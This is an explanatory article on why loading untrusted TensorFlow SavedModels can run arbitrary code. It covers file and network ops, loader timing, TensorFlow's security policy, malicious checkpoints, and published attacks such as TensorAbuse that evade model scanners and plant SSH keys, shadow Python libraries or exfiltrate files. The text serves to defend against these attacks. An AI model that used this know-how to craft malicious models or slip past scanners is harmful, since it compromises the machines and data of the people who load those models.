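# Sandboxing untrusted machine-learning models: why loading a TensorFlow graph can run arbitrary code

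## What a saved TensorFlow model contains and how it runs

TensorFlow is Google's open-source library for building, training and running machine-learning models. A model here is a numerical calculation together with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the calculation gives useful answers. Training can be slow and expensive, so people save finished models to disk and share them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) counts over 2.1 million models on Hugging Face Hub, one of the most popular sharing sites, and cites a 2024 survey of Python developers that put TensorFlow's usage at 48%.

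A saved TensorFlow model contains a calculation as well as weights, and TensorFlow runs that calculation on the recipient's machine. Most of the operations a model can use are arithmetic, but a few read files, write files or use the network. Opening a stranger's model therefore gives the stranger some access to the computer. The extent and timing of that access depend on how the format works.

### Ops, kernels and graphs

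TensorFlow builds every calculation from operations, or ops. An op is a named step with typed inputs, outputs and settings. For example, MatMul multiplies two matrices, and ReadFile returns the contents of the file at a given path. Ops pass data to each other as tensors, which are arrays of numbers or strings.

An op is a declaration, and a kernel is the compiled code that carries it out on a given device, such as a processor or a graphics card. (This is unrelated to the operating-system kernel.) TensorFlow's built-in kernels are installed with TensorFlow, not stored in the model file. The file contains op names, and TensorFlow matches each name to a kernel already on the machine.

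A computation graph is a set of ops joined by the data that passes between them. TensorFlow saves a graph by serializing it, which means converting it from an object in memory into bytes that can be stored on disk. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. The serialized graph is a GraphDef, encoded as a protocol buffer, a general-purpose data format. As *A Tool Developer's Guide to TensorFlow Model Files* explains, programmers describe a data structure in a text file, and a tool generates the code to load and save it.

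A GraphDef, whose format is defined in TensorFlow's *graph.proto*, contains a list of nodes, version numbers, debugging information and a library of functions. Each node names an op. If the library contains a function of that name, the node calls that function; otherwise the name must belong to an op that TensorFlow itself supports. A model's author can therefore define any number of new functions, but must build them all from the ops that TensorFlow supplies.

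### The files in a SavedModel

SavedModel is TensorFlow's directory format for a complete model. A typical one looks like this:

```
my_model/
    saved_model.pb
    fingerprint.pb
    keras_metadata.pb          (older Keras models only)
    variables/
        variables.index
        variables.data-00000-of-00001
    assets/
    assets.extra/
```

The program is in `saved_model.pb`. According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, this file also holds the model's signatures, which are named entry points that accept and return tensors. If a model has only one signature, it is usually named `serving_default`. In rare cases, the file holds several variants of the model, each with its own graph and identified by tags such as "serve" or "gpu".

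When a developer saves a Python function, TensorFlow saves the graphs it got by tracing that function, that is, by running the Python code and recording the ops it calls. It saves none of the original Python source. In an example from *A Tour of SavedModel Signatures* (Ellis, 2021), a function that has been called once with a single number and once with a list of three numbers is saved as two separate graphs. If a user later calls the loaded function with a kind of input that wasn't traced, the call fails because there is no Python code to trace again. A C++ program or a phone can also run the model because it contains no Python.

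The `variables` directory holds a checkpoint, which stores variable values in an index file and one or more data files. TensorFlow's checkpoint guide describes restoring as matching saved values to objects that already exist, so a checkpoint does nothing without a graph or program from somewhere else. A SavedModel directory also contains the graph. Digregorio and colleagues accordingly describe SavedModel as "self-contained" and a bare checkpoint as not self-contained.

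The `assets` directory holds files that the graph needs while running. Usually this is a text file listing words, which a language model loads into the table that converts words to numbers. TensorFlow ignores `assets.extra`, which is for notes to the model's users. The `fingerprint.pb` file holds several 64-bit hashes that identify the model's contents but don't verify who made it.

Older models from Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, have one more file. The tutorial site ApX describes `keras_metadata.pb` as a record of the architecture, loss function, optimizer state and metrics, from which Keras can rebuild its own model object and not just a callable graph. (Keras is also where the rule about Python code has an exception, since a Keras Lambda layer can store compiled Python in a model file.)

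### A small graph, node by node

The core of a single neural-network layer is the calculation y = Wx + b. If W is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), b is the column (1, 1), and the input x is the column (1, 2), then Wx is (2, 7) and y is (3, 8).

Every node in a graph has the fields that TensorFlow's *node_def.proto* defines: a name unique within the graph, the name of an op, a list of inputs, optionally a device to run on, and any settings the op requires. The table shows the calculation in that form, slightly simplified. The nodes in the last two rows read a file and have nothing to do with the calculation.

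| Name | Op | Inputs | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | Placeholder | none | float, 2 × 1 |
| `W` | VarHandleOp | none | float, 2 × 2 |
| `b` | VarHandleOp | none | float, 2 × 1 |
| `W_value` | ReadVariableOp | `W` | float |
| `b_value` | ReadVariableOp | `b` | float |
| `product` | MatMul | `W_value`, `x` | float |
| `y` | AddV2 | `product`, `b_value` | float |
| `path` | Const | none | string, "notes.txt" |
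| `contents` | ReadFile | `path` | none |

The placeholder is where the caller's input enters. `W` and `b` are only references to variables. The checkpoint stores their values, six numbers in all, and the two ReadVariableOp nodes fetch them. In a recent SavedModel, these nodes would be inside a function in the library. Functions there cannot hold their own variables, so `W` and `b` would be passed as extra arguments, and a separate entry in the file records which saved variables to pass.

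The file-reading node has the same fields as the matrix multiplication node. A GraphDef has no field for permissions and no separate section for ops that access resources outside the graph. In the table, `y` does not depend on `contents`, so TensorFlow can skip the file read when a caller requests only `y`. Adding `^contents` to the input list of `y` would make TensorFlow finish the read before starting the addition. The caret marks a control input, which sets the order of execution without passing data.

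TensorFlow's *io_ops.cc* (2015) declares ReadFile in four lines, which give the op's name, a string input called "filename", a string output called "contents", and a rule that each of the two is a single value. The kernel that implements it, in a separate source file from TensorFlow (2015), checks that the path is a single value, opens whatever file is at that path and copies all of it into the output. The WriteFile kernel does the reverse, writing a string to the file at a given path after creating any missing directories. Neither kernel checks the path against a list of permitted locations, so the op succeeds if the operating system lets the process open the file.

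### From disk to result

A SavedModel goes through roughly these stages between the disk and an answer:

1. **Parsing.** The loader decodes `saved_model.pb` from bytes into a GraphDef, a set of signatures and a list of saved objects. No op has run yet.
2. **Graph construction.** The loader registers the function library and makes each definition into something a program can call. It recreates the saved objects, with the variables still empty, and connects each function to the variables it uses.
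3. **Shape inference.** While building a graph, TensorFlow works out the size of each op's output from the sizes of its inputs, without computing any values. A 2 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 1 column gives a 2 × 1 column; a column of three would raise an error. For ReadFile the check covers only whether the path is a single string, and which path it is plays no part.
4. **Restoring variables.** The values of `W` and `b` come out of the checkpoint.
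5. **Running initializers.** Some objects need more than a stored value before they are usable, and the loader runs functions from the file to prepare them.
6. **Calling a signature.** The user's program picks a signature and supplies `x`. TensorFlow runs the kernels, each as soon as its inputs are ready, and returns `y`.

Optimization can happen at more than one point in this list. Before TensorFlow executes a graph for the first time, it may rewrite the graph into a faster equivalent, for instance by computing a duplicated operation only once. This happens during loading for an initializer and at the first call for a prediction function.

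### What runs at loading, and what waits for the first prediction

TensorFlow's source code shows that a file op in a model can take effect either when someone loads the model or when someone runs it, depending on where in the file the op sits. Published accounts disagree about the timing. *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, an advisory from the software-security company JFrog, places the danger at loading and leaves its "Model Query" checkbox empty. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes ops that act when someone runs the model, and its demonstrations run the model with an input to get the effect.

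The loader for models saved with TensorFlow 2 (TensorFlow, 2018) ends by looping over the restored objects. Whenever an object is a resource that needs preparing, such as a lookup table, the loader calls the object's `_initialize` function, which comes from the model file. (The loader creates a blank resource whose own `_initialize` only raises an error, then replaces that function with the stored one.) In eager mode, the default in version 2, TensorFlow executes each op immediately, so the initializer runs during loading. In the older graph mode, the loader adds the initializer to a list for the program to run later. Later releases have reorganized the loader but keep the same loop.

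The loader can also run saved functions other than initializers. If a saved function uses a resource, the loader must obtain that resource to connect it to the function, and according to a comment in the code, this step also "executes restored functions". A resource can also include a function for its own disposal, which the loader attaches to the object to run when the object is destroyed.

The loader runs initializers because a word table is empty until something reads the word list from `assets`, and the model cannot produce any output before then. But the loader does not check which ops an initializer contains, so the same call that fills a table can also run a function that writes into the user's home directory.

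Models in the older TensorFlow 1 style have one flat graph instead of a library of traced functions. The file names one op in that graph as the restore op and may name another as the initialization op. During loading, the compatibility loader from TensorFlow (2019) runs the restore op to fill in the variables, then runs the initialization op if there is one. According to its documentation, the user does not have to run either manually. TensorFlow's *Module* page for `tf.saved_model.main_op`, a deprecated helper for writing such initializers, likewise describes a sequence of ops that runs during loading.

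Loading does not run signatures or ordinary functions. The loader only rebuilds them and attaches them to the model object. As Ellis describes it, loading registers the function definitions and a later call executes them. JFrog's examples put the file op inside the model's call function, so they would act at the first prediction, not at loading as the advisory says. JFrog's broader warning is still right, because an op inside an initializer does act at loading. HiddenLayer describes its own demonstrations correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude that a model is harmless until somebody asks it for a prediction.

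This matters most for people who inspect models. JFrog suggests looking for suspicious ops with a short script that begins by calling `tf.saved_model.load`. In eager mode, that call runs the model's initializers before the analyst has seen any nodes. Decoding `saved_model.pb` as a plain protocol buffer also shows the nodes, but it stops after the first stage in the list above, before any op runs.

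### Computing anything and touching the machine

TensorFlow graphs can contain branches and loops, because some ops choose between two functions and others repeat a function while a condition holds. With enough memory, a graph built from these ops can compute more or less anything that a conventional program can. People sometimes explain the danger by pointing out that graphs are therefore Turing-complete, or nearly so.

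But loops and branches alone give an attacker little power. If every op in a graph is pure, meaning that it only turns input tensors into output tensors, then even with unlimited loops and branches the graph can only return wrong answers and use up the machine's time and memory. It can't open a file unless there is a bug in a compiled kernel. By contrast, a graph with no loops and a single WriteFile node can overwrite any file that the process may write to.

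So the danger comes from ops with side effects, which act on something outside the graph. Loops and branches make those ops more useful to an attacker, for example by letting a graph search through directories. Removing TensorFlow's file and network ops would eliminate most of the problem described so far, even with loops left in, while removing only the loops would help very little.

TensorFlow marks some ops as "stateful", but this flag is an unreliable guide to what a model can do to the computer. TensorFlow's *op_def.proto* defines the flag for ops that have a side effect or whose behavior depends on anything besides their inputs. TensorFlow's declarations set it for WriteFile but not for ReadFile, even though the result of reading a file depends on what is on the disk. The definition also covers reading a variable and printing a message, both of which are normal in a harmless model.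 The flag was intended for the optimizer, which must never merge two stateful ops and tries not to move them between devices.

### The attacker and the victim

Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who crafts a malicious model file to compromise the system of whoever loads it. The attacker wants arbitrary code execution, the ability to make a process run instructions the attacker chooses.

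The attacker supplies only the saved model, including every node in the graph, the function library, the initializers, the variable values and the assets. The attacker has no account on the victim's machine and cannot change the victim's own program or replace TensorFlow's kernels. The victim downloads the model directory, loads it and perhaps runs some predictions, as users of shared models normally do. The attack needs no administrator rights. The process runs with the victim's ordinary permissions, which on a researcher's workstation often cover the home directory, the training data and any passwords or access keys stored in files.

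File access is not strictly code execution, but a process that can write files can often change a script or program that the machine will run later. According to TensorFlow's security policy, models are programs, and users should assume that loading an untrusted graph amounts to executing arbitrary code. Digregorio and colleagues likewise conclude that SavedModel allows arbitrary code execution "by design". Much of the worry about model files has centered on pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, whose files can call functions while a program is loading them. SavedModel doesn't use pickle, and Digregorio and colleagues class it among the formats that store data rather than code. They still give it the same verdict as pickle, because the data describes a program that TensorFlow then runs.

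TensorFlow does not restrict the permissions of an untrusted model. An older version of TensorFlow's security policy, which HiddenLayer quotes, states that a running graph may read and write files, send and receive data over the network and start other processes, with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The same passage adds that TensorFlow "itself is not a sandbox". A sandbox limits what a process can reach. Those limits have to come from outside the process, because a model that can run code inside it could switch off any limits set there.

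## TensorFlow's security policy on untrusted models

TensorFlow's maintainers publish a security policy, "Using TensorFlow Securely", alongside the source code. It gives advice on untrusted models, checkpoints and input data, and defines which problems the maintainers will accept as vulnerabilities. They promise to fix vulnerabilities as security problems, but a problem they reject may never be fixed. Security engineers call a barrier a security boundary if its maintainers promise to treat any way through it as a vulnerability. The policy shows where TensorFlow has such boundaries, and there is none around a model file.

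The maintainers have substantially rewritten the policy at least once. They advised users both before and after the rewrite to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and did not treat a model's file access as a flaw. The larger changes concern lists of safe ops, and bugs that only a malicious model can trigger.

### Dating the two versions

The earlier text of TensorFlow's policy was in use by November 2019, the date of a software package that includes it. A later copy from TensorFlow gives the same advice on models with small edits, such as "allow" in place of "whitelist". The maintainers had also replaced a promise to acknowledge every report within one business day with an offer to deal with reports as quickly as possible given "the size of the team and the number of reports".

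The rewrite probably dates from 2023. On 30 March 2023, a security researcher, 5stars217 (2023), still paraphrased the earlier wording in *on malicious models*. The current wording was in place by 16 April 2024, when the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, quoted it in a public notice. The rewrite may have come early in that period. In late August or September 2023, a participant in a GitHub discussion about reporting flaws in Keras (psmoros, 2023) proposed that Keras should "similarly" direct people to Google's Bug Hunters reporting form. TensorFlow's current policy uses that form, while the earlier one gave an email address, so at least the reporting instructions had probably changed by then.

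### Sandboxes and safe ops

In the earlier policy, the maintainers compared running a graph to running a program in an interpreted language such as Python. A careful programmer can write Python that handles untrusted input safely, but it is very easy to write Python that doesn't, and a bug in the interpreter can make even careful code unsafe.

Someone who supplies kernels, or the Python code that builds a graph, can run their own code. TensorFlow's maintainers told users to assume the same of someone who supplies only a serialized graph. They said a common defense, an allowlist of permitted ops, was "possible in theory", but they still recommended a sandbox such as nsjail, a Google tool that restricts what a Linux process can reach.

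They did not explain how an allowlist can fail in practice, but their advice about untrusted inputs suggests one answer: "there are bugs in any software system of sufficient complexity". An allowlist that leaves out WriteFile prevents a model from using that op to write a file, but it doesn't help if a bug in a permitted op's kernel lets a crafted graph take over the process.

TensorFlow's maintainers are blunter in their current policy, where they write that using an untrusted model or graph is "equivalent to running untrusted code" and that anyone who needs to do it should use a sandbox. They now link to Google's general guide to code sandboxing and no longer name nsjail. They have removed the sentence saying that TensorFlow is not itself a sandbox and the passage about safe ops, so the policy no longer mentions filtering ops. In a passage on shared models, they also write that there are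 currently "no good ways to detect malicious models/graphs/checkpoints", which rules out scanning as a substitute for isolation.

An allowlist depends on the permitted kernels being sound, and the maintainers now promise less about those kernels than they used to. However, removing the passage doesn't prove that they had decided allowlists were useless.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The earlier policy defined vulnerabilities relative to each op's specification. FileWriter is supposed to write files, so the maintainers did not count its doing so as a vulnerability, even if the model's author was malicious. MatMul is supposed to multiply matrices, so it would be a vulnerability if it let someone run arbitrary code. The general rule was that TensorFlow should never terminate uncleanly or access memory it does not own, and that any bug that caused either was a vulnerability.

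The maintainers discuss a less obvious case involving `tf.tile`, which builds a large tensor by repeating a smaller one. A 1,000 × 1,000 tensor of 4-byte numbers takes 4 megabytes. If a graph repeats it 1,000 times in each direction, the result needs 4 terabytes, more memory than almost any machine has, and TensorFlow should return an error. The vulnerability is in TensorFlow if TensorFlow itself crashes, but in the surrounding program if that program crashes because it doesn't handle the error. TensorFlow's 2021 security advisories include an overflow and crash in `tf.tile`.

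Under the policy, the maintainers now recognize memory corruption in an op as a security issue "only if" it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". Memory corruption occurs when a program writes to memory it should not, and an attacker can sometimes use it to execute code.

For example, suppose a user uploads a picture to a company's well-made image classifier, and the picture makes one of the classifier's ops write outside its memory. If the user can exploit that error, it counts as a vulnerability, because the model is benign and only the input is hostile. Now suppose a researcher builds a graph with one op, gives the op a nonsensical size that no real model would use, and gets the same error. The earlier policy treated this as a vulnerability, but the current one does so only if the researcher can also find a realistic model that triggers the error.

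The table applies both versions to several cases. Some answers come directly from the policy, and others follow from its general rules.

| Is this a vulnerability in TensorFlow? | Earlier policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| A model's file-writing op writes a file | No | No |
| A crafted graph makes MatMul run an attacker's code | Yes | Only if a production-grade, benign model can trigger the flaw |
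| A crafted graph makes TensorFlow crash uncleanly | Yes | No |
| A malicious PNG image takes over a process running a trusted model | Yes | Yes |
| A malicious video file does the same | Yes | No, since video is not a listed safe format |
| A malicious checkpoint triggers a file write that the graph already contains | No, the graph is at fault | No |

The current policy also sets a higher standard of evidence. A researcher who reports memory corruption that a model can trigger should demonstrate an exploit against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published on TensorFlow Hub. Under the earlier rule, it was enough to show that TensorFlow accessed memory it did not own. Demonstrating an exploit is much harder, and some memory errors that are dangerous in other people's models may not be reachable through Alphabet's.

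The argument for the narrower rule is that an attacker who controls the whole graph gains little from a memory bug. Such an attacker can already use WriteFile, so fixing MatMul would not keep them out. The maintainers reason the same way about eager mode, in which TensorFlow skips the shape-inference functions and therefore any safety checks inside them. They rate the security impact as low because an attacker would need to control the model, which is already equivalent to code execution. (They still advise against serving models in eager mode, partly because it is slow.)

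This reasoning works only if the attacker can use every op, which isn't true when a service relies on an allowlist. If the service permits only arithmetic ops, a malicious graph can't use WriteFile, and a memory bug in MatMul may be the attacker's only way around the restriction. Fixing the bug matters most in this case, but the current policy excludes it because the model is malicious. The maintainers might well fix the bug anyway as an ordinary defect, but the service's operator can no longer count on them to handle it as a security problem.

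Some public records are consistent with the narrower definition, but they don't prove that it changed how anyone handled reports. The bug-bounty site huntr lists several TensorFlow reports from February 2024 as "informative", including a floating-point exception in BatchMatMul, an op that multiplies many pairs of matrices. The site stack.watch, which tracks published vulnerabilities, counts 201 for TensorFlow in 2021, 164 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 1 in 2024. A stricter definition would tend to lower these numbers, but so would better code or less interest from researchers.

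### How a checkpoint can choose what a graph does

Using an untrusted checkpoint with a trusted graph can be unsafe, even though a checkpoint holds only variable values. The earlier policy gives the example of a graph containing a `tf.cond`, an op that runs one of two branches. In this graph, one branch is harmless, the other is unsafe, and a variable determines which one runs. The variable's value is in the checkpoint, so whoever supplies the checkpoint chooses the branch.

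The maintainers had in mind services that let users submit checkpoints for a fixed model, for instance to compare their quality. Suppose a company does this with an image classifier, and its engineers have left a debugging feature in the graph. A variable called `debug` controls it:

- If `debug` is 0, the graph classifies the image.
- If `debug` is 1, the graph writes the image to a file and then classifies it.

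The company's own checkpoint sets `debug` to 0. A contestant submits a checkpoint with good weights and `debug` set to 1. TensorFlow restores the 1 like the millions of other numbers, and at the next prediction the graph takes the second branch, which saves users' images to disk. The contestant has not added or changed any nodes, so comparing the company's `saved_model.pb` with a trusted copy would show no difference.

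Testing the graph with the company's own checkpoint would not reveal the problem either, because `debug` would be 0 in every test. An auditor has to work out what the graph could do with any variable values, which is much more work. The maintainers therefore advised anyone who accepts checkpoints to both audit the model carefully and run it in a sandbox.

The contestant's checkpoint can only select among things the graph can already do. If both branches contained nothing but arithmetic, a malicious checkpoint could only make the answers wrong, unless it exploited a bug in a kernel or in the code that reads checkpoints.

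The current policy replaces this example with a more serious one, in which a program builds a file path from a string variable. If a graph reads its word list from the path stored in a variable called `vocab_path`, a malicious checkpoint can point it at a file of passwords. The attacker can name any file that the process has permission to read, rather than only choosing between two branches. If the program writes to the path, the attacker can choose which file it overwrites. The maintainers warn that such a checkpoint could lead to "arbitrary read/write/executions".

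According to TensorFlow's security policy, the risk of loading an untrusted checkpoint depends on "the code or graph" that uses it. Ordinary Python code can use a restored value as a path or a network address, so an audit of the graph alone could miss the problem. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping paths, addresses and switches like `debug` out of the variables.

TensorFlow's current security policy discourages running untrusted checkpoints, and the maintainers don't treat a flaw as a vulnerability if it affects security only in a discouraged use. In 2021 they published an advisory about missing validation during checkpoint loading. Under the current policy, they might not accept a report of the same flaw.

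### What the maintainers consider safe

The current policy names two activities that should be safe with untrusted material. One is compiling a model with XLA, a compiler that turns a model's calculations into efficient code for a particular processor, or with JAX, a Google library for numerical computing that uses XLA. Compiling through the entry points that their documentation recommends "should be safe", according to the policy. The maintainers exclude some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools, which its developers did not design for untrusted data. The assurance covers only compilation, so someone who compiles a stranger's model and then runs the result is still running untrusted code.

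The other activity is reading input data in certain formats. The maintainers chose them on the basis of the security history of the libraries that read them:

- **Images:** PNG, BMP and GIF
- **Audio:** WAV
- **Other data:** CSV tables, protocol buffers (PROTO), and raw bytes that TensorFlow converts directly into numbers (RAW and RAW_PADDED)

Users should sandbox the processing of untrusted data in any other format, including every format that the add-on package tensorflow-io handles. JPEG is not on the list, so a website that classifies its visitors' JPEG photos needs a sandbox, at least for decoding them, even if the model is trustworthy.

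"Safe" here means that the maintainers will treat a security flaw in reading these formats as a vulnerability, so each format on the list is a security boundary in the sense above. The decoders can still have bugs, and the advisory list includes a memory error in the PNG decoder and a crash on GIF files with several frames. Protocol buffers are on the list, but this covers decoding a GraphDef, not running it.

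The current policy on inputs is in one way more permissive than the earlier one. The maintainers used to advise isolating any part of a system that untrusted input could reach, because software has bugs and because "it is easy to write models which must not be exposed to untrusted inputs". The list of formats addresses only the first reason. A model that uses a string from a CSV file as a file path will open whatever file the user names, even if the CSV reader works perfectly.

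### Who is responsible

The maintainers do not consider documented behavior a defect. Some legitimate models need file access, and a graph that writes a file is using TensorFlow as intended. Similarly, people don't generally consider Python vulnerable because a Python script can delete files. The llama.cpp project, which makes a program for running language models, has a similar policy that users should "always execute untrusted models" in an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine.

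Critics answer that people who run a Python script know it is a program, while many people who download a model don't know that it is one too. Google and the CERT Coordination Center disagreed in 2024 over a related problem, the Python code that Keras models can carry in Lambda layers. Google said the issue was "sufficiently covered in documentation" and therefore not a vulnerability. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) argues that TensorFlow's written policy differs from the one users assume. Users may expect a trusted library to run only its own code and a model only to compute a prediction, not to contact a network. The center asked framework developers and model distributors to bring the written policy and the software closer to those expectations where possible.

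5stars217 agrees with the maintainers that the behavior is "by design" but reports that it still surprises people. These people think of a model as a pure function, and most ops do behave that way, which probably makes the exceptions harder to anticipate.

TensorFlow's maintainers are right that WriteFile has no defect to repair, so calling it a vulnerability would not tell anyone what to fix. But a warning in the source-code repository is weak protection for someone who gets a model from a sharing site and may never visit the repository. Digregorio and colleagues found that some frameworks and sharing sites do not address security, while some of the others shift responsibility to another part of the sharing process. They also found that security-related wording in documentation strongly affects how safe users feel, which supports the current policy's blunt language, at least for people who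 read it.

Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) also advises model makers to save models in a safe file format, or convert them to one before sharing them. It lists SavedModel among the common binary formats and warns that the contents of binary files are hard to verify. If model makers followed this advice, fewer recipients would have to deal with executable graphs. The advice does little to protect recipients from a malicious supplier, who will pick whichever format suits the attack.

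Despite Google's objection, the center published its Keras notice with a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. It wanted to give users something to act on, and they could install a newer version of Keras that blocks some of these models. A CVE for WriteFile would not help users in this way, because there is no corrected version.

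## Attacks built from TensorFlow's own operations

An attacker can use TensorFlow's own ops, each working as its developers intended, to build a graph that attacks the machine it runs on. The attack needs no bug in TensorFlow and no Python code in the model. Screening out such models requires recognizing them by their ops, which is much harder than searching for ReadFile and WriteFile.

### ReadFile and WriteFile

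JFrog illustrates each of these ops with a small model. One model reads a Linux machine's list of user accounts and returns it as the output. Another overwrites the file that lists the keys accepted for remote login to an account, then returns its input plus two, so the caller still gets a normal-looking answer. The security company Palo Alto Networks notes in *Understanding Model Threats* that such an attack need not affect a model's performance, so the user may never learn of it.

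To steal a file with ReadFile, an attacker also needs a way to get the contents out, because the op only puts them in a tensor inside the victim's process. If a researcher runs JFrog's first model on a laptop, only the researcher sees the list of accounts. But if a company runs customers' models on its servers and returns the outputs, a customer who submits the same model receives the company's file, and the graph doesn't need a network op. WriteFile does its damage as soon as it runs, so the attacker doesn't need to get anything out.

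Scanners check for both ops. Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner that flags any SavedModel containing an op the company considers potentially malicious. A separate entry in its threat database, *PAIT TF 302*, covers only ReadFile.

Finding one of these ops doesn't prove that a model is malicious. JFrog warns that many legitimate machine-learning libraries use both, and that many models use ReadFile to load input data from a path the user supplies. An analyst therefore has to find out which file the op will open. This is easy if the path is a constant in the graph, like "notes.txt" in the earlier table, but harder if the graph assembles the path while running. If the path comes from a string variable, the analyst also has to look in the checkpoint.

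### TensorAbuse

An attacker can also avoid ReadFile and WriteFile. The TensorAbuse attack gets file and network access from less obvious parts of TensorFlow instead. Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *My model is malware to you*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025.

Zhu and colleagues first had to find out which of TensorFlow's programming interfaces still take effect when a saved model runs, because many don't. If a model's author calls Python's own `open` function inside a function that TensorFlow is tracing, Python opens the file once, on the author's machine, and the saved graph doesn't include the call. If the author calls TensorFlow's `tf.io.read_file` instead, TensorFlow records a ReadFile node, which opens a file on the machine of whoever runs the model. An attacker can use only interfaces that are saved in the graph this way, which they call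 persistent.

The researchers developed one technique to find persistent interfaces, which are those that survive saving, and another that uses large language models to analyze and classify what each interface can do. In TensorFlow 2.15.0 they found 1,083 persistent interfaces, not all of them dangerous, with five main capabilities. They used 20 of these interfaces to build five attack primitives, basic steps that an attacker can combine, and then made four complete attacks from the primitives.

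*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) names two of the ops that such attacks can use. FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 reads a model's training data from files of equal-sized records. Any file can be read as a series of one-byte records, so the op can also read a private key. DebugIdentityV3, part of TensorFlow's debugger, passes a tensor through unchanged but can also send a copy to an address in its settings.

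*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the four attacks in the table. The last column adds the conditions each attack depends on.

| Attack | What the model does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| File leak | Reads a sensitive file, such as a private login key, and sends it to the attacker's server | The process can read the file and make outgoing connections |
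| IP exposure | Sends a request to the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's network address | The process can make outgoing connections |
| Code execution | Creates a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library | A Python program later imports that library and finds the attacker's file first |
| Shell access | Adds the attacker's key to the victim's list of accepted login keys and sends the attacker the username | The machine accepts remote logins, and the attacker can reach it |

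These conditions often hold on a research server. On a laptop behind a home router, the shell-access attack would usually fail because the attacker couldn't connect to the machine, but the file leak would still work. All four attacks take effect at inference, when someone requests a prediction, though an attacker could put many of the same ops in an initializer instead.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks against Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the open-source scanner ModelScan, and none detected any of them. ModelScan supports SavedModel, but according to Ali and Case it relies on predefined lists of unsafe functions, imports and operators. Such a scanner can't flag a dataset op that is missing from its lists.

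Four attacks are a small sample, and the people who tested the scanners also designed the attacks. The test found a gap in the scanners but did not measure how many malicious models had passed through it. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed that the attacks work by running all four from the published code. Their monitoring tool, one of several later detectors that researchers have tried on TensorAbuse, detected each attack acting on the host.

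Zhu and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and said they were working with all three on the problem. Scanner developers can add the ops to their lists. Google has fewer options, because TensorFlow's security policy treats a model's file access as intended behavior and removing the ops would break legitimate programs. In September 2025, two researchers at Palo Alto Networks wrote that the scanners on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub still missed some stealthy attacks of this kind. In November 2026, Ali and Case reported that no existing scanner caught all of 29 published evasion techniques. Some of those techniques abuse TensorFlow's interfaces, but others use different formats, so the result doesn't show how many of the TensorFlow attacks still get through.

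### How a written file becomes running code

None of the four TensorAbuse attacks, as Digregorio and colleagues describe them, needs an op that starts a program. The model only writes a file, and some other program later runs the contents or acts on them. This works because computers are full of files that programs trust on account of where they are:

- **Startup files.** A command shell runs the commands in a user's startup file whenever the user opens a new terminal.
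- **Libraries.** When a Python program imports a library, Python searches a list of directories in order and uses the first match. A file with the right name in an early directory takes the place of the real library.
- **Login keys.** A remote-login server reads a list of accepted keys. The list contains no code, but someone whose key is on it can log in and run whatever they like.

For example, suppose a researcher tests a downloaded image classifier on Monday. It labels the pictures correctly but, during the first prediction, also adds a line to the shell's startup file. The researcher finds the model too slow and deletes it. On Wednesday the researcher opens a terminal, and the shell runs the attacker's line. TensorFlow isn't running by then, so the researcher has little reason to suspect the deleted model.

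The delay between changing a file and running the attacker's code also makes the attack harder to detect. A tool that watches only for new processes would record nothing unusual when the model runs, because the model only changes a file. The attacker doesn't have to make that file executable, because shells and Python read scripts as text. The attacker's code runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so if an administrator's program imports the false library, the attacker gains more access than the model had.

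JFrog's example overwrites the whole list of login keys, which locks out legitimate users and may alert them. The TensorAbuse attack instead adds a key to the list, so existing users can still log in.

Palo Alto Networks also lists overwriting other models and datasets among the possible effects. An untrusted model could replace a trusted one stored on the same disk, and anyone who later loaded the trusted model would run the attacker's graph instead. All of these routes work only if the file survives and another program finds it, so a sandbox that discards the model's files after each run blocks them.

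### Searching for hidden powers with a language model

In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025), the Palo Alto Networks researchers who reported the remaining gap, describe a similar search on a newer version of TensorFlow, 2.18.0. They thought scanners could easily catch ReadFile, WriteFile and ordinary network calls because these are so conspicuous. They therefore looked for ops that are officially meant for something else but still let an attacker read files, write files, send data over a network or receive it.

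They gave the job to an agent, a language model that works in a loop. The agent decides on its next step, uses a tool, reads the result and decides again. It had four tools:

- The first picks out the functions in a TensorFlow source file that survive saving. It turns the source code into a tree of its grammatical parts, and a language model judges the structure.
- The second judges whether such a function could provide any of the four abilities.
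- The third looks up the function in TensorFlow's official documentation.
- The fourth searches the web for bug reports, tutorials and discussions that mention behavior missing from the documentation.

The agent goes through the source files and produces a report that groups its finds by ability, each with an explanation and sample code. Nabeel and Starov found that the language model sometimes struggled to write working code for such rarely used functions, so they recommend that a person check the samples. They published a short list of finds that they had verified by hand:

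| Function | Ordinary purpose | What Nabeel and Starov list it for |
|---|---|---|
| FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | Supplying training data | Reading a file |
| InitializeTableFromTextFile | Filling a lookup table | Reading a file |
| SaveSlices | Saving tensors | Writing a file |
| PrintV2 | Printing messages | Appending to a file |
| `rpc_client` | Connecting to another machine | Receiving data |
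| `rpc_call` | Calling a function on another machine | Sending data |
| DebugIdentity | Debugging | Sending data |

InitializeTableFromTextFile is the most awkward of these ops to block. Harmless models use it because it can fill the word tables of language models, and TensorFlow normally runs it during loading. Banning it would reject those models along with any malicious ones.

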